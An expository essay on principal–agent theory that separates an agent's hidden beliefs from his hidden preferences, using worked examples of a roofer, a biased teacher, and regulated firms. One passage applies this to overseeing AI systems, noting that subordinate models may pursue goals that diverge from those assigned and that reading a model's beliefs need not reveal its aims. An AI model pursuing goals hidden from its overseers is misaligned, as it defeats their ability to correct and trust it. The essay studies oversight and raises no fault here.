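# Hidden Information versus Hidden Preferences in Principal–Agent Theory

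## What a principal may not know about an agent

The principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, for advice or work, and the two have different aims and different information. Economists use it to study employment, insurance, medicine, regulation and the running of companies. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace the problem to these two differences. Either one alone does little harm. If the agent shares the principal's aims, he will use what he knows for her benefit, and the two need only find a way to communicate. If he has different aims but she knows everything about him, she can write a contract that controls him completely. A principal who learns what the agent knows, but not what he wants, is in neither of these positions.

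A homeowner with a leaking roof cannot climb up to look at it, so she calls a roofer, who can. He may have seen that the rafters have rotted, in which case she needs a new roof, or that they are sound, in which case a patch will do. Economists use the term "state" for a fact like this, which affects the right decision and which the agent may know better than the principal. She also does not know what he wants. Roofers differ in how much they mind two weeks of heavy work, which determines the lowest price each would accept for it. A number that describes an agent's wants, such as his cost of effort or his leaning towards one option, is a preference parameter. Finally, she does not know his action, which here is how carefully he seals the joints that she will never inspect.

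Arrow (1984) introduced the standard terms "hidden action" and "hidden information" in *The Economics of Agency*. In a hidden-action problem, the agent does something the principal cannot observe. Arrow's example is a patient who cannot check whether a physician is being diligent. This problem is also called moral hazard, an older term from insurance. In a hidden-information problem, the agent has observed something the principal has not. The principal may then see the agent's action and still not know whether it was the right one. For example, a homeowner can watch a new roof go on without knowing whether the old one needed replacing.

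### The agent's type as a pair

Suppose a patch costs the roofer £1,000 and is worth £3,000 to the homeowner if the rafters are sound, but nothing if they have rotted. A new roof is worth £12,000 to her if the rafters have rotted, but only £3,000 if they are sound, because it then only stops the leak, as a patch would. It costs the roofer £4,000 in materials plus what he would want for a fortnight's labour, which is £2,000 for one type of roofer and £4,000 for another.

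Let *s* be the state, θ the preference parameter, *a* what the roofer does and *t* what she pays him. Her payoff is *v*(*a*, *s*) − *t*, so the state determines which job she ought to want. His payoff is *t* − *c*(*a*, θ), so the preference parameter determines what he will do for a given sum.

Economists call everything the agent privately knows at the outset his type. Here his type is a pair, (*b*, θ), where *b* is his belief about the state and θ is his cost of labour. Suppose an inspection leaves him either 90 per cent sure or 10 per cent sure that the rafters have rotted. If his cost of labour can also take two values, there are four possible types. His action is not part of his type, because he chooses it later.

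Belief reading is the assumption that the principal observes *b* directly but not θ. It reduces the four types to two. The principal learns what the roofer believes about the rafters, but not whether he is right. When he is 90 per cent sure of rot, she should order a new roof, but if his confidence is well founded, she will still replace a sound roof one time in ten.

*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) builds a general model on the split between hidden information and hidden preferences, and illustrates it with a school and a teacher. The teacher sees a student's performance ω and proposes a grade *a*. The school's loss is (*a* − ω)², while the teacher's is (*a* − ω − λ)², where λ is a bias the school does not know. If the performance merits 70 and the bias is 5, the teacher's favourite grade is 75, and a school that accepts it has a loss of 25. The school knows roughly how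 performances are distributed but knows nothing about λ. In this model the principal cares about the preference parameter only because it governs how the agent responds to her rules, just as the homeowner cares how much the roofer minds ladders only because she has to hire him.

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) starts from the same position, with an agent who has private information about each of several decisions and a principal who is unsure of the agent's preferences. *Robust Mechanism Design* (Morris and Bergemann, 2004) studies groups of players and separates their "belief types" from their "payoff types". It shows that in one setting with money payments, a planner can extract the players' beliefs in full but must still distinguish players who have the same beliefs and different payoffs. Those beliefs are about the other players rather than about rafters, but a principal who reads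 an agent's beliefs faces the same remaining task.

### What a contract has to satisfy

The payment *t* is what economists call a transfer. It has to clear two hurdles. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by walking away, so the homeowner must pay at least £6,000 for a new roof from one sort of roofer and at least £8,000 from the other. (Both figures take his outside option, meaning what he gets if he refuses, to be worth nothing.)

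The incentive constraint requires that the action the principal wants be the agent's best choice among those open to him. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, writes it as an inequality in which expected pay minus cost is at least as high for the intended action as for any other. Suppose careful sealing costs the roofer an extra £300 in effort and raises the chance of a dry first winter from 60 to 90 per cent. A flat fee gives him no reason to take that care. A bonus *B* for a dry winter does if 0.3*B* is at least £300, so the bonus must be at least £1,000.

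The contract also needs an incentive constraint that gives the agent a reason to advise honestly. If the homeowner pays £1,200 for a patch and £9,000 for a new roof, the roofer with lower costs makes a profit of £200 on the patch and £3,000 on the new roof, so he has an incentive to report rot even when there is none.

Limited liability sets a minimum on the transfer from the principal to the agent. The homeowner can hold back the £1,000 bonus when the roof leaks, but she cannot collect £20,000 from a man who does not have it. Carroll sets the minimum at zero, so the agent never has to pay the principal, though he may earn nothing.

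Commitment is the principal's ability to bind herself in advance. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare assume full commitment, meaning that the principal will not change the wage schedule later even if a change would benefit both sides. In *Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) assumes that courts will punish anyone who provably breaks the agreement. The homeowner might commit by making a binding promise to give the job to whoever inspects the roof. Without that promise, the roofer may expect her to take his findings to a cheaper rival, which gives him less reason to inspect the roof.

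The first best is the outcome the principal would reach if she observed the agent's information, preferences and actions. The homeowner would order a patch for a sound roof and a new roof for a rotten one, insist on careful work, and pay only what the job costs the roofer. Ignoring the small cost of care, she would keep £2,000 in the first case and either £6,000 or £4,000 in the second. Laffont and Martimort show that under these conditions the principal does as well by delegating as she would by doing the work herself at the agent's cost. Rasmusen uses the term "cost of the agency problem" for the difference in welfare between the first best and the best outcome available under unequal information.

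### Which secret the textbooks have in mind

In most textbook models of hidden information, which many authors call adverse selection, the agent's secret is a preference parameter. Carroll defines hidden information as a case where one party knows something that "affects preferences". Laffont and Martimort, in their introduction, define adverse selection as private information about a cost or a valuation. Their chapter on it opens with examples that sound like states of the world: the weather that only the tenant farmer observes, the difficulty of a legal case that only the advocate can judge, and the prospects of investments that only the broker knows. In the model that follows, however, the principal buys some quantity of a good from an agent, and the only thing she does not know is whether the agent's cost per unit is low or high.

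Arrow also treats hidden preferences as hidden information. After defining hidden information as an unshared observation, Arrow gives the example of a monopoly utility whose customers have either high or low demand. The utility cannot tell which customer is which, so it must leave the high demanders some surplus to keep them from taking the offer meant for the low demanders. These customers hide how much they want the service. A few pages later, Arrow puts under the same heading bidders for oil leases who have carried out geological studies and hide their estimates of what lies underground.

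The difference matters because of what economists prove with these models. Suppose the homeowner and the roofer both know that the rafters have rotted. The repair is worth £12,000 to her, and she thinks his cost is equally likely to be £6,000 or £8,000. If she offers £8,000, he accepts whatever his cost, and she gains £4,000. If she offers £6,000, he accepts only if his cost is £6,000, so she gains £6,000 half the time, or £3,000 on average. She does better to offer £8,000, which gives the lower-cost roofer £2,000 more than he needed. Economists call this an information rent, which is what an agent earns above his outside option because the principal does not know his type. If she knew his cost, she would pay exactly that, gain £5,000 on average, and leave him no rent.

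This is the familiar result that revealing the agent's type removes his rent. In Laffont and Martimort's version, a principal who knows the unit cost pays exactly that cost for each unit, and the agent makes zero profit. The theorem applies to a principal who learns θ, not to one who learns only the agent's beliefs, which are the other half of his type. In the example, the homeowner already knew everything the roofer believed about the rafters, and the rent was still £2,000.

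Hidden information and hidden preferences cannot always be cleanly separated. Bad weather is a fact about the world, but it also raises the tenant's cost of growing each bushel. Laffont and Martimort's broader definition of adverse selection, private information about a parameter of the agent's own optimisation problem, covers both. A landlord who could read the tenant's beliefs about the weather would therefore learn part of the tenant's cost. A reasonable test is whether two agents with the same evidence would still differ in the lowest price they would accept. Any remaining difference is a matter of preference, which reading their beliefs would not reveal.

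Other authors draw the boundary by timing. In *The theory of contracts*, Hart and Holmstrom reserve "adverse selection" for information the agent holds before he signs, and use "hidden information" for what he learns afterwards. Their standard case of hidden information is an expert manager whose investment decisions the owners can see but cannot judge. Under this scheme, a roofer who inspects the rafters before signing is a case of adverse selection, while one who inspects them after signing is a case of hidden information, even though both learn the same thing. Rasmusen, who also sorts by timing, concedes that not all of these terms are firmly established. Below, "hidden information" means only the agent's unseen knowledge or beliefs about the state, and "hidden preferences" means preference parameters that he knows and the principal does not.

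### The question and the checks that answer it

The principal observes *b* but not θ, and she may or may not observe *a*. The question is how much closer she comes to the first best than if she had observed none of the three, and what the agent still earns.

Standard results do not answer this question directly, because most of them cover cases where only one thing is hidden from the principal. Hart and Holmstrom note that in the usual hidden-action model, the principal knows the agent's preferences and can therefore work out what he will do without watching him. The homeowner used that knowledge when she set the bonus at £1,000. If she does not know whether careful work would cost the roofer £300 or £600, she cannot tell whether the right bonus is £1,000 or £2,000.

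The distinction matters for overseeing AI systems. Some researchers are trying to read what a system believes from its internal activity, but an overseer who knew a system's beliefs would still not necessarily know what it is disposed to pursue. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the economic framework fits when one model hands subtasks to others, because the subordinate models see text that the supervisor does not, their parameters are hard to interpret, and their goals may diverge from the assigned ones. Like the textbooks, they define hidden information as private information about the agent's type, so an overseer who borrows a theorem from this literature has to check whether it concerns what the agent knows or what it prefers.

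An analyst can take the question in steps.

1. Can the principal act on the information herself? A school that could see each performance would write down the grade, and the teacher's bias would cease to matter. A homeowner who knows everything the roofer believes still needs a roofer.
2. If the agent must do the work, what does his unseen effort cost her once she knows the state?
3. Can she sort agents by preference through screening, that is, by offering choices that different types will take up differently, and what does the sorting cost?
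4. Do the agent's beliefs give his preferences away? Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, treats belief and willingness to pay as two separate unknowns, and much depends on whether they are.
5. When should she read the beliefs, and what should she promise before she does?
6. How large do hidden information, hidden preferences and hidden action turn out to be where economists have measured them, in credit and insurance markets?
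7. What can she still do if money has no hold on the agent?
8. How well can anyone read the beliefs of an AI system at present, and do the earlier answers carry over?

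## Checking whether the principal can act on the information herself

In the school example, the teacher wants every grade to be too high by a bias λ, and losses are squared as before. Suppose the student's performance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.1, or ten marks out of a hundred. If the school can read the teacher's belief about the performance and enter the grade itself, its loss is zero. This would still be true if λ were 0.3 or negative, or if the school didn't know λ.

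The value of this depends on how well the school could do without it. With no information, the school's best policy is to give everyone 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of the performance, 1/12, or 0.0833. The square root of that is 0.29, so the grade is typically off by 29 marks. The school can do better by asking the teacher, or by letting him decide within limits.

All these figures assume that the teacher knows the performance exactly. If his estimate is typically off by five marks in either direction, each figure rises by 0.0025, including the zero, and the differences between them stay the same.

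### Asking the agent

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice as a game between a better-informed sender (the agent) and a receiver (the principal) whose decision affects both. The agent learns the state and sends a message. The principal, who has not committed to any response, then does whatever seems best to her. Economists call this cheap talk because the agent faces no direct penalty for sending a false message.

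If the school took the teacher's reports at face value, he would report 0.6 when he saw 0.5, and the school would soon stop doing so. In an example from Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), the state can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and the sender's bias is 3/16. A sender who sees 0 would rather report ¼, because that brings the decision within 1/16 of his favourite instead of 3/16. If the bias were below 1/8, however, reporting ¼ would overshoot his favourite by so much that he would prefer to tell the truth. An agent with coarse information and a small bias may therefore already be honest, in which case the principal gains nothing by reading his beliefs.

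The teacher can always distort his report a little when the scale is continuous. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium the sender then reveals only which of several bands the state lies in. Suppose the teacher says either "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *c*. The school gives the average of the band he reports, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". A teacher who sees a performance exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two grades, so his favourite grade, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them. This gives *c* = 0.3, with grades of 0.15 and 0.65.

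A band of width *w* contributes *w*³/12 to the expected loss, so the total is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or 0.0308. Under Wolitzky's version of the indifference condition, each band is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, so three bands cannot fit between 0 and 1.

A longer conversation barely helps. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that even a neutral mediator who adds noise to the messages cannot bring the loss below λ(1 − λ)/3, which is 0.0300 here. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of talk reach this minimum without a mediator.

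The teacher is worse off too. In any such equilibrium, his expected loss equals the school's plus λ², so under cheap talk he loses 0.0408. He would prefer the school to read his beliefs and grade accordingly, because every grade would then be ten marks below his favourite and he would lose only 0.01.

### Letting the agent decide within limits

In Bengt Holmström's model of delegation, the agent makes the decision. The principal first commits to a set of permitted decisions, then the agent learns the state and picks the one he likes best. In *Optimal Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show that when the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens, her problem reduces to choosing this set.

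A teacher who can set any grade adds ten marks to each one, so the school's loss is 0.1², or 0.01, a third of the loss from cheap talk. A cap on grades reduces the loss further. A cap at *c* binds for performances between *c* − 0.1 and 1, whose average is (*c* + 0.9)/2. The school's best single grade for these students is their average performance, so the best cap is 0.9. Students below 0.8 then get ten marks too many, which contributes 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0080 to the loss. Everyone from 0.8 upwards gets 0.9, which contributes 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007. The total is 0.0087, a typical error of nine marks.

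Goltsman and colleagues prove that no rule without payments does better, even one that uses lotteries. To bring the average grade closer to the truth, the school would have to stop the teacher from overstating. Without payments, it can penalize overstating only by making the higher grades more uncertain, and that uncertainty hurts the school more than the more accurate average helps it.

A school that knows the teacher adds exactly ten marks might want to subtract ten from whatever he chooses. If it announced this as a rule, he would add twenty. If it did so without warning, it would break its commitment, and if the teacher expected that, the two would be back to cheap talk. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out generally that in this setting any misalignment, however small, leaves the principal willing to override the agent's recommendation. Delegation does better than cheap talk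 because the principal has given up the power to override him.

The cap of 0.9 also depends on knowing how performances are distributed. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and judge each rule by its loss in the worst state. A principal who sees the state loses nothing under any distribution. If she can't see it and the bias is 0.1, letting the agent choose anything from 0 to 1 guarantees a loss of at most 0.01, and the best randomised rule lowers that by about 0.01 per cent. With a bias of 0.5, randomising cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17.

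Reading the agent's beliefs helps the principal more when their preferences are further apart. In the uniform case, the best cap leaves a loss of λ² − 4λ³/3, where λ is the bias. The loss is 0.0087 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.0540 for a bias of 0.3. At a bias of 0.5 it reaches 0.0833, and the cap does no better than giving every student the same grade.

### Reading the bias instead of the belief

Now suppose the school does not know the bias either. It may be 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chances. A teacher with bias λ who faces a cap of *c* adds λ to every performance below *c* − λ and gives *c* to the rest. Adding up the squared errors gives an expected loss of

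λ²(*c* − λ) + [λ³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this at the rate λ² − (1 − *c*)². If the school does not know λ, its best cap therefore makes (1 − *c*)² equal to the average of λ², which is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, so the cap is 0.776. The school then loses 0.0108 with the milder teacher and 0.0556 with the more biased one, an average of 0.0332.

If the school learns each teacher's bias, it can set the cap at 0.9 for the milder teacher and 0.7 for the other. Its losses are then 0.0087 and 0.0540, an average of 0.0313. This removes about 6 per cent of the loss and reduces the typical error from 18.2 marks to 17.7. If the school could instead observe the teacher's belief about the performance, it could remove all of the loss without knowing his bias.

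The school gains so little from learning the teacher's bias because it can use that knowledge only to move the cap. Below the cap, the teacher adds his ten or thirty marks whether or not the school knows which to expect.

With squared losses and a uniform state, the school cannot get the same benefit by offering a choice of ranges and seeing which the teacher picks. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, proves that no such menu beats a single common cap in this case. The school would like to give the more biased teacher the lower cap, but he is keener on high grades, so he would choose the range with the higher cap. Menus become useful only when losses rise less steeply than the square of the error.

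With other numbers, learning the bias helps more. If the teacher is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.5, learning which reduces the school's loss by just under a quarter, from 0.0539 to 0.0417. In other cases, learning the bias doesn't help at all. Suppose the school knows that the teacher is ten marks out but not whether he is generous or severe. It can permit any grade from 0.1 to 0.9. The floor never restrains a generous teacher and the cap never restrains a severe one, so the school loses 0.0087 with either, the same as if it had known which he was.

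### When disclosing the bias makes things worse

If the agent only gives advice, learning his bias can hurt the principal. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare an expert who must disclose his bias with one who need not, and find many settings in which both the expert and the decision maker are better off without disclosure.

The teacher who may be generous or severe shows how this can happen. Suppose he recommends his favourite grade, or the nearer of 0.1 and 0.9 if his favourite falls outside that range. When the school hears 0.6, either a generous teacher saw 0.5 or a severe one saw 0.7. Both are equally likely, so the school's best grade is 0.6. It follows the advice, and the teacher has no reason to distort it. The same holds at the ends of the scale. A recommendation of 0.9 almost always comes from a generous teacher who saw something between 0.8 and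 1, and the average of those is 0.9. The school loses 0.0087, as much as under the best delegation rule, even though it has made no commitment. The teacher loses 0.0027.

If the teacher has to disclose that he is generous, the school discounts what he says, he exaggerates to compensate, and they end up with the two bands of ordinary cheap talk. The school's loss rises to 0.0308 and the teacher's to 0.0408.

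Biases in the same direction give a more mixed result. If the school knows the teacher's bias is 0.3, a single message conveys nothing, because the teacher would always say "high". The school then loses 0.0833, against 0.0308 with the milder teacher, for an average of 0.0571. If the bias stays hidden, both types can say "low" or "high", and the school loses 0.0777 and 0.0412 respectively, for an average of 0.0595. Hiding the bias makes the more biased teacher more informative, as Li and Madarasz also find, but here it makes the milder teacher less credible, which increases the school's average loss.

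The school's expected loss in each case, taking the most informative equilibrium with a single message, is as follows.

| Teacher's bias | School hears a message, then decides | School sets limits, teacher decides | School reads the belief, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, known | 0.0308 | 0.0087 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.3, hidden | 0.0595 | 0.0332 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.3, disclosed | 0.0571 | 0.0313 | 0 |
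| +0.1 or −0.1, hidden | 0.0087 | 0.0087 | 0 |
| +0.1 or −0.1, disclosed | 0.0308 | 0.0087 | 0 |

These results concern an adviser who can say anything. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, study an adviser who can stay silent but cannot lie, and who may know nothing. In their model, disclosing the adviser's bias hurts the client if the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to be informed. A client who knows that the adviser is biased upwards treats silence as a sign of bad news, and so overreacts when the adviser is silent only because he has nothing to report. Disclosure helps the client if the adviser always knows the state.

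### Experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest

Laws on conflicts of interest usually require advisers to reveal their bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosure by having people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for their estimator's accuracy and paid the others according to how high the estimate was. They disclosed this second incentive to only some of the estimators whose advisers had it. Decision Science News adds that advisers could read the estimators' instructions, but estimators could not read the advisers' instructions.

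*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviews this experiment and several that followed. Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the estimators'. A later experiment replaced the coins with house prices in Pittsburgh, and the estimators again earned less after disclosure.

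Loewenstein and colleagues attribute the result to psychology. Advisers feel freer to mislead someone they have warned, and people who receive advice tend to stay too close to the first number they hear. Li and Madarasz describe a different mechanism, in which everyone reasons correctly and the adviser gets no benefit from disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues also suggest, citing Sobel and Crawford, that disclosure would probably work among perfectly rational people, but Li and Madarasz's result is a reason to doubt that.

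Another experiment in the review bears more directly on whether people can act on information themselves. Advisers recommended one of two die rolls to a "chooser", and each roll had its own set of prizes. Roll A had more than twice the expected value of roll B, and about 92 per cent of people preferred it in pilot tests. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took B. When these advisers recommended B without disclosing their interest, 52 per cent of choosers followed the advice, compared with 81 per cent when they disclosed it. The choosers reported trusting the advice less after disclosure but feeling more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation.

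The form that gave choosers the advice also had information about the prizes for both rolls, so they did not depend wholly on the adviser. Most still took the worse option. The information did not help people who felt unable to go against the adviser. Choosers resisted bad advice more often when they decided in private, had time to cool off, or learned of the adviser's conflict of interest secretly from a third party.

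Experimenters have reached different conclusions about disclosure, as Li and Liu note. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar design with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

### Where reading the belief falls short

A principal may read an agent's belief and still not know what to do about it. In *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, Auster and Pavoni study an agent who knows of options the principal has never thought of, and find conditions under which he prefers to keep her unaware of them. A homeowner might correctly read that her roofer thinks a purlin has slipped, but not know that it can be jacked back into place for less than the price of a new roof.

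A principal who only partly understands the agent's information can do worse by deciding alone than by delegating. Suppose the school can tell only whether the teacher thinks a performance belongs in the upper or the lower half of the scale. If the school sets the grades itself, it gives 0.25 or 0.75 and loses 0.0208, more than twice the 0.0087 it would lose by letting the teacher grade under a cap. It would have to distinguish at least four equal bands to do better than that by grading alone. With only two bands, the school does better to leave the grading to the teacher and use what it knows to tighten the limits. A cap of 0.4 for the lower half and 0.9 for the upper reduces the loss to 0.0073.

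Delay has a similar effect. If the state typically moves by 0.1 between when the principal reads the belief and when she acts, she loses 0.01, and a capped agent who acts immediately does better. A large number of decisions also limits the benefit. A school that has time to read the teacher's beliefs about only one student in ten, and leaves him to grade the rest under the cap, avoids only a tenth of the 0.0087 loss.

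The last condition is that the principal can do without the agent once she knows what he knows. In the model in *gaining control by losing control*, a principal who faces neither hidden effort nor hidden information always does best to perform the task herself, but this assumes she can. If the school can dictate a grade but cannot check what the teacher enters, he adds his ten marks and the loss returns to 0.01, however well the school has read his beliefs. The homeowner is in a worse position because, whatever she reads, she still needs the roofer to do the work, and to do it carefully when she isn't watching.

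## Working out the effort problem that remains

A principal who cannot watch the agent work sees only the result. Learning his beliefs about the state helps her with the effort problem only if it helps her interpret that result. In some cases, she can then infer exactly how hard he worked.

### When knowing the state reveals the effort

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied a regulator who pays a firm to provide a service. She can see the cost of the service but not how hard the firm's manager worked to reduce it, and he knows more than she does about how cheaply the firm could run. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), an earlier model by David Baron and Roger Myerson had treated the firm's cost as fixed, so lack of effort could not cause overruns.

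In the model, the observed cost is *s* − *e*, where *s* is what the service would cost if the manager made no effort and *e* is what his effort saves. Suppose a water company's *s* is £100 million if its pipes are sound and £104 million if they are old, and that saving *e* million costs the manager the equivalent of *e*²/20 million in effort. Saving another million is worthwhile until the extra effort costs him a million, which happens at *e* = 10, where his total effort cost is £5 million. The first best is therefore an observed cost of £90 million with sound pipes or £94 million with old ones, plus £5 million to compensate the manager for his effort.

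A regulator who sees a cost of 94 cannot tell whether the pipes are old and the manager saved 10, or the pipes are sound and he saved only 6. The effort of saving 10 costs him 5, while saving 6 costs him only 1.8. If she pays 5 to any manager who says his pipes are old and reaches 94, a manager with sound pipes will also say they are old and make a profit of 3.2.

In Laffont and Martimort's version of the model, the regulator asks for less effort when the pipes are old. If the two conditions are equally likely, her best choice is to accept a cost of 98 from a manager who reports old pipes and pay him 1.8. A manager with sound pipes could make the same report and reach 98 by saving only 2, at an effort cost of 0.2. He would keep the remaining 1.6, so she must leave him a rent of that amount to make him aim for 90 instead. Her total spending averages 98.2. The manager with sound pipes in effect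 works for a fixed price and bears all of any overrun, while the one with old pipes bears only 60 pence of each extra pound.

If the regulator can read the manager's belief about the pipes, and he is right about them, she can find his effort by subtracting the cost from *s*. She sets a target of 90 or 94, depending on *s*, and pays him 5 if he meets it and nothing if he misses it. Her spending falls to an average of 97, and the manager earns no rent. Once she knows *s*, she only has to pay enough to satisfy the participation constraint, with nothing extra for the incentive constraints. She still needs to know how much he dislikes effort to set the payment at 5.

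Laffont and Martimort call cases like this "false moral hazard", because a manager's type and the cost he has to reach together determine how hard he works. In this example, learning the condition of the pipes would be worth up to 1.2 million. *When is Knowledge Acquisition Socially Beneficial in the Laffont–Tirole Regulatory Framework?* (Zimper and Molefinyane, 2021) considers a regulator who can hire an expert to improve her estimate of the firm's type. When raising public money does more harm, she gains more from knowing the type, but the expert also costs society more.

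### Luck, risk and empty pockets

The subtraction no longer reveals effort if luck also affects the cost. A regulator who knows the pipes are sound and sees a cost of 93 cannot tell whether the manager was lazy or a hard frost raised the cost.

Luck alone does not create an effort problem, however. The regulator can offer the manager a fixed price of 95 for sound pipes and let him keep whatever he does not spend. He keeps every pound he saves, so he saves 10, and on average he breaks even. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that a principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average pay. She also gains nothing from it if she can tell afterwards exactly how his action led to the result, as when the regulator can work out the manager's effort by subtraction. Effort becomes a problem when luck obscures it and the agent either dislikes risk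 or cannot cover a loss.

Suppose an agent works on a project that is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 0.4 if he makes no effort and 0.8 if he does, and effort costs him 16. Effort therefore raises the project's expected value by 40, to 80. If the principal could observe effort, she would pay him 16 for it and keep an expected 80 − 16 = 64, which is the first best.

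Suppose first that the principal cannot see the agent's effort, but he is risk-neutral and has enough money to pay a fine. She can pay him 24 for a success and fine him 16 for a failure. If he works, he receives 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 16 = 16 on average, which just covers his effort. If he does not, he receives 0.4 × 24 − 0.6 × 16 = 0, so he is no better off. The principal still keeps 64. She could also sell him the project for 64 and let him keep the proceeds.

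Neither arrangement is possible if the agent has no money. The principal then cannot pay him less than zero for a failure, so the whole incentive has to come from a bonus for success. As with the roofer's bonus for a dry winter, the bonus must be at least the cost of effort divided by the rise in the probability of success, which here is 16/0.4 = 40. The agent now receives 0.8 × 40 = 32 on average, which is 16 more than his effort costs him, and the principal keeps 48.

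This 16 is his limited-liability rent. It equals what he would get by doing nothing, since an idle agent still collects the bonus four times in ten. The principal has to make working at least as attractive as idling. Laffont and Martimort show that each unit he can afford to lose reduces the rent by one. An agent who could put up a deposit of 10 would have a rent of 6, and one who could put up 16 would have none. Because the principal already knows everything the agent knows about this project, the rent does not come from hidden information, and reading his beliefs would not change any of these figures.

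The rent can also lead her to give up on effort that is worth its cost. If success were worth only 70, effort would add 28 to the project's value at a cost of 16. But she would have to pay 32 to get it, so she pays nothing and accepts a success rate of 0.4. The total gain to both parties is then 28 instead of 40. Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa show in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* that, under a standard condition on how effort affects results, the best achievable welfare is at most *n* times what the parties actually reach, where *n* is the number of effort levels the agent can choose from. With two levels, as here, the parties get at least half the possible gain.

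Risk aversion causes a different kind of loss. Suppose the agent has enough money to pay a fine, but values pay of *x* at 20(√(1 + *x*/10) − 1), so each extra unit of pay matters less to him than the last. If the principal could see his effort, a flat payment of 22.4 would just compensate him for it. If she can't, she has to pay him 38.4 for a success and fine him 9.6 for a failure, which costs her 28.8 on average. He is no better off than with the flat payment, because the extra 6.4 only compensates him for the risk. In Laffont and Martimort's formula, this loss rises with the square of the effort cost and is larger when the result is a poorer guide to effort.

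### Adding a project the agent prefers

Now suppose there are two projects, A and B, and only one of them suits the circumstances. Each is equally likely to be the suitable one, and only the agent knows which it is. The suitable project behaves as before, while the other always fails however hard he works. The principal sees which project the agent runs, and the agent still has no money to lose. The agent also enjoys working on A, perhaps because it will look good on his CV, and this is worth 18 to him whether or not the project succeeds.

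Suppose the principal pays the same bonus of 40 for success on either project. When A is suitable, the agent recommends it and works, and the principal keeps 48. When B is suitable, he can earn his rent of 16 by recommending B and working, but he can still enjoy his 18 by recommending A and making no effort, even though the project fails. He therefore always recommends A, and the principal gets 48 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 24.

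She can correct this by paying more for success on B. The bonus must be 42.5 to make B as attractive to him as a failed A, since 0.8 × 42.5 − 16 = 18. He then recommends the suitable project every time. She keeps 48 when it is A and 0.8 × 57.5 = 46 when it is B, an average of 47. If her pay rules require the same bonus for both projects, she can raise both to 42.5 and keep 46.

If the principal reads the agent's belief about which project is suitable, she can order that project and pay a bonus of 40, which leaves her with 48. Reading his belief is therefore worth 24 to her if the bonus is fixed at 40, but only 1 if she can set a separate bonus for each project.

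The agent does about equally well in each case. His average gain, counting his enjoyment of A, is 26 under either bonus scheme and 25 when the principal reads his belief. When the bonus is fixed at 40, most of the loss comes from running the wrong project, which benefits nobody much. Even when the principal reads his belief, the agent still earns a rent of 16 because she cannot see his effort. If she could see his effort as well, she could pay him just 16 for it and keep at least 64.

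Reading the agent's belief is worth little when pay can adjust, because he already has something to lose by giving bad advice. Recommending the wrong project costs him his rent of 16. If his private benefit from A were 16 or less, he would be honest without extra pay, and reading his belief would gain the principal nothing. At a benefit of 18, she has to make up a shortfall of 2 in the half of cases where B is suitable, which costs her 1 on average. A benefit of 30 would raise that average cost to 7.

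Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, find a similar overlap when a buyer cannot see a seller's production cost or his effort to reduce overheads. A low-cost seller earns enough from his private information to put up a deposit against failure, so he makes the first-best effort. High-cost sellers earn too little to cover a deposit, and the buyer gets even less effort from them than she would if effort were the only thing she could not see.

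The two problems can also make each other worse. In Laffont and Martimort's model of insurance, the insurer has to make high-risk customers bear part of their losses so that they take care. These customers dislike that risk, so rewarding them for not posing as low-risk becomes more expensive. The insurer therefore gains more from learning a customer's type when she can't see how carefully he behaves.

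### Using the state to judge the result

So far, the principal has used the state to choose the project. She can also use it to interpret success or failure. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when a principal who already sees the outcome should also make pay depend on a second signal. His answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that she should whenever the signal would change the estimate of the agent's effort she makes from the outcome alone.

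Let *x* be the outcome, *y* the signal and *a* the agent's action. The signal is worthless only if the joint probability of *x* and *y* factors into *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*), so that the action affects only the factor that does not involve the signal. In that case, *x* is a sufficient statistic for *a*. If the probability does not factor this way, a contract that uses *y* can make both parties better off, however noisy *y* is.

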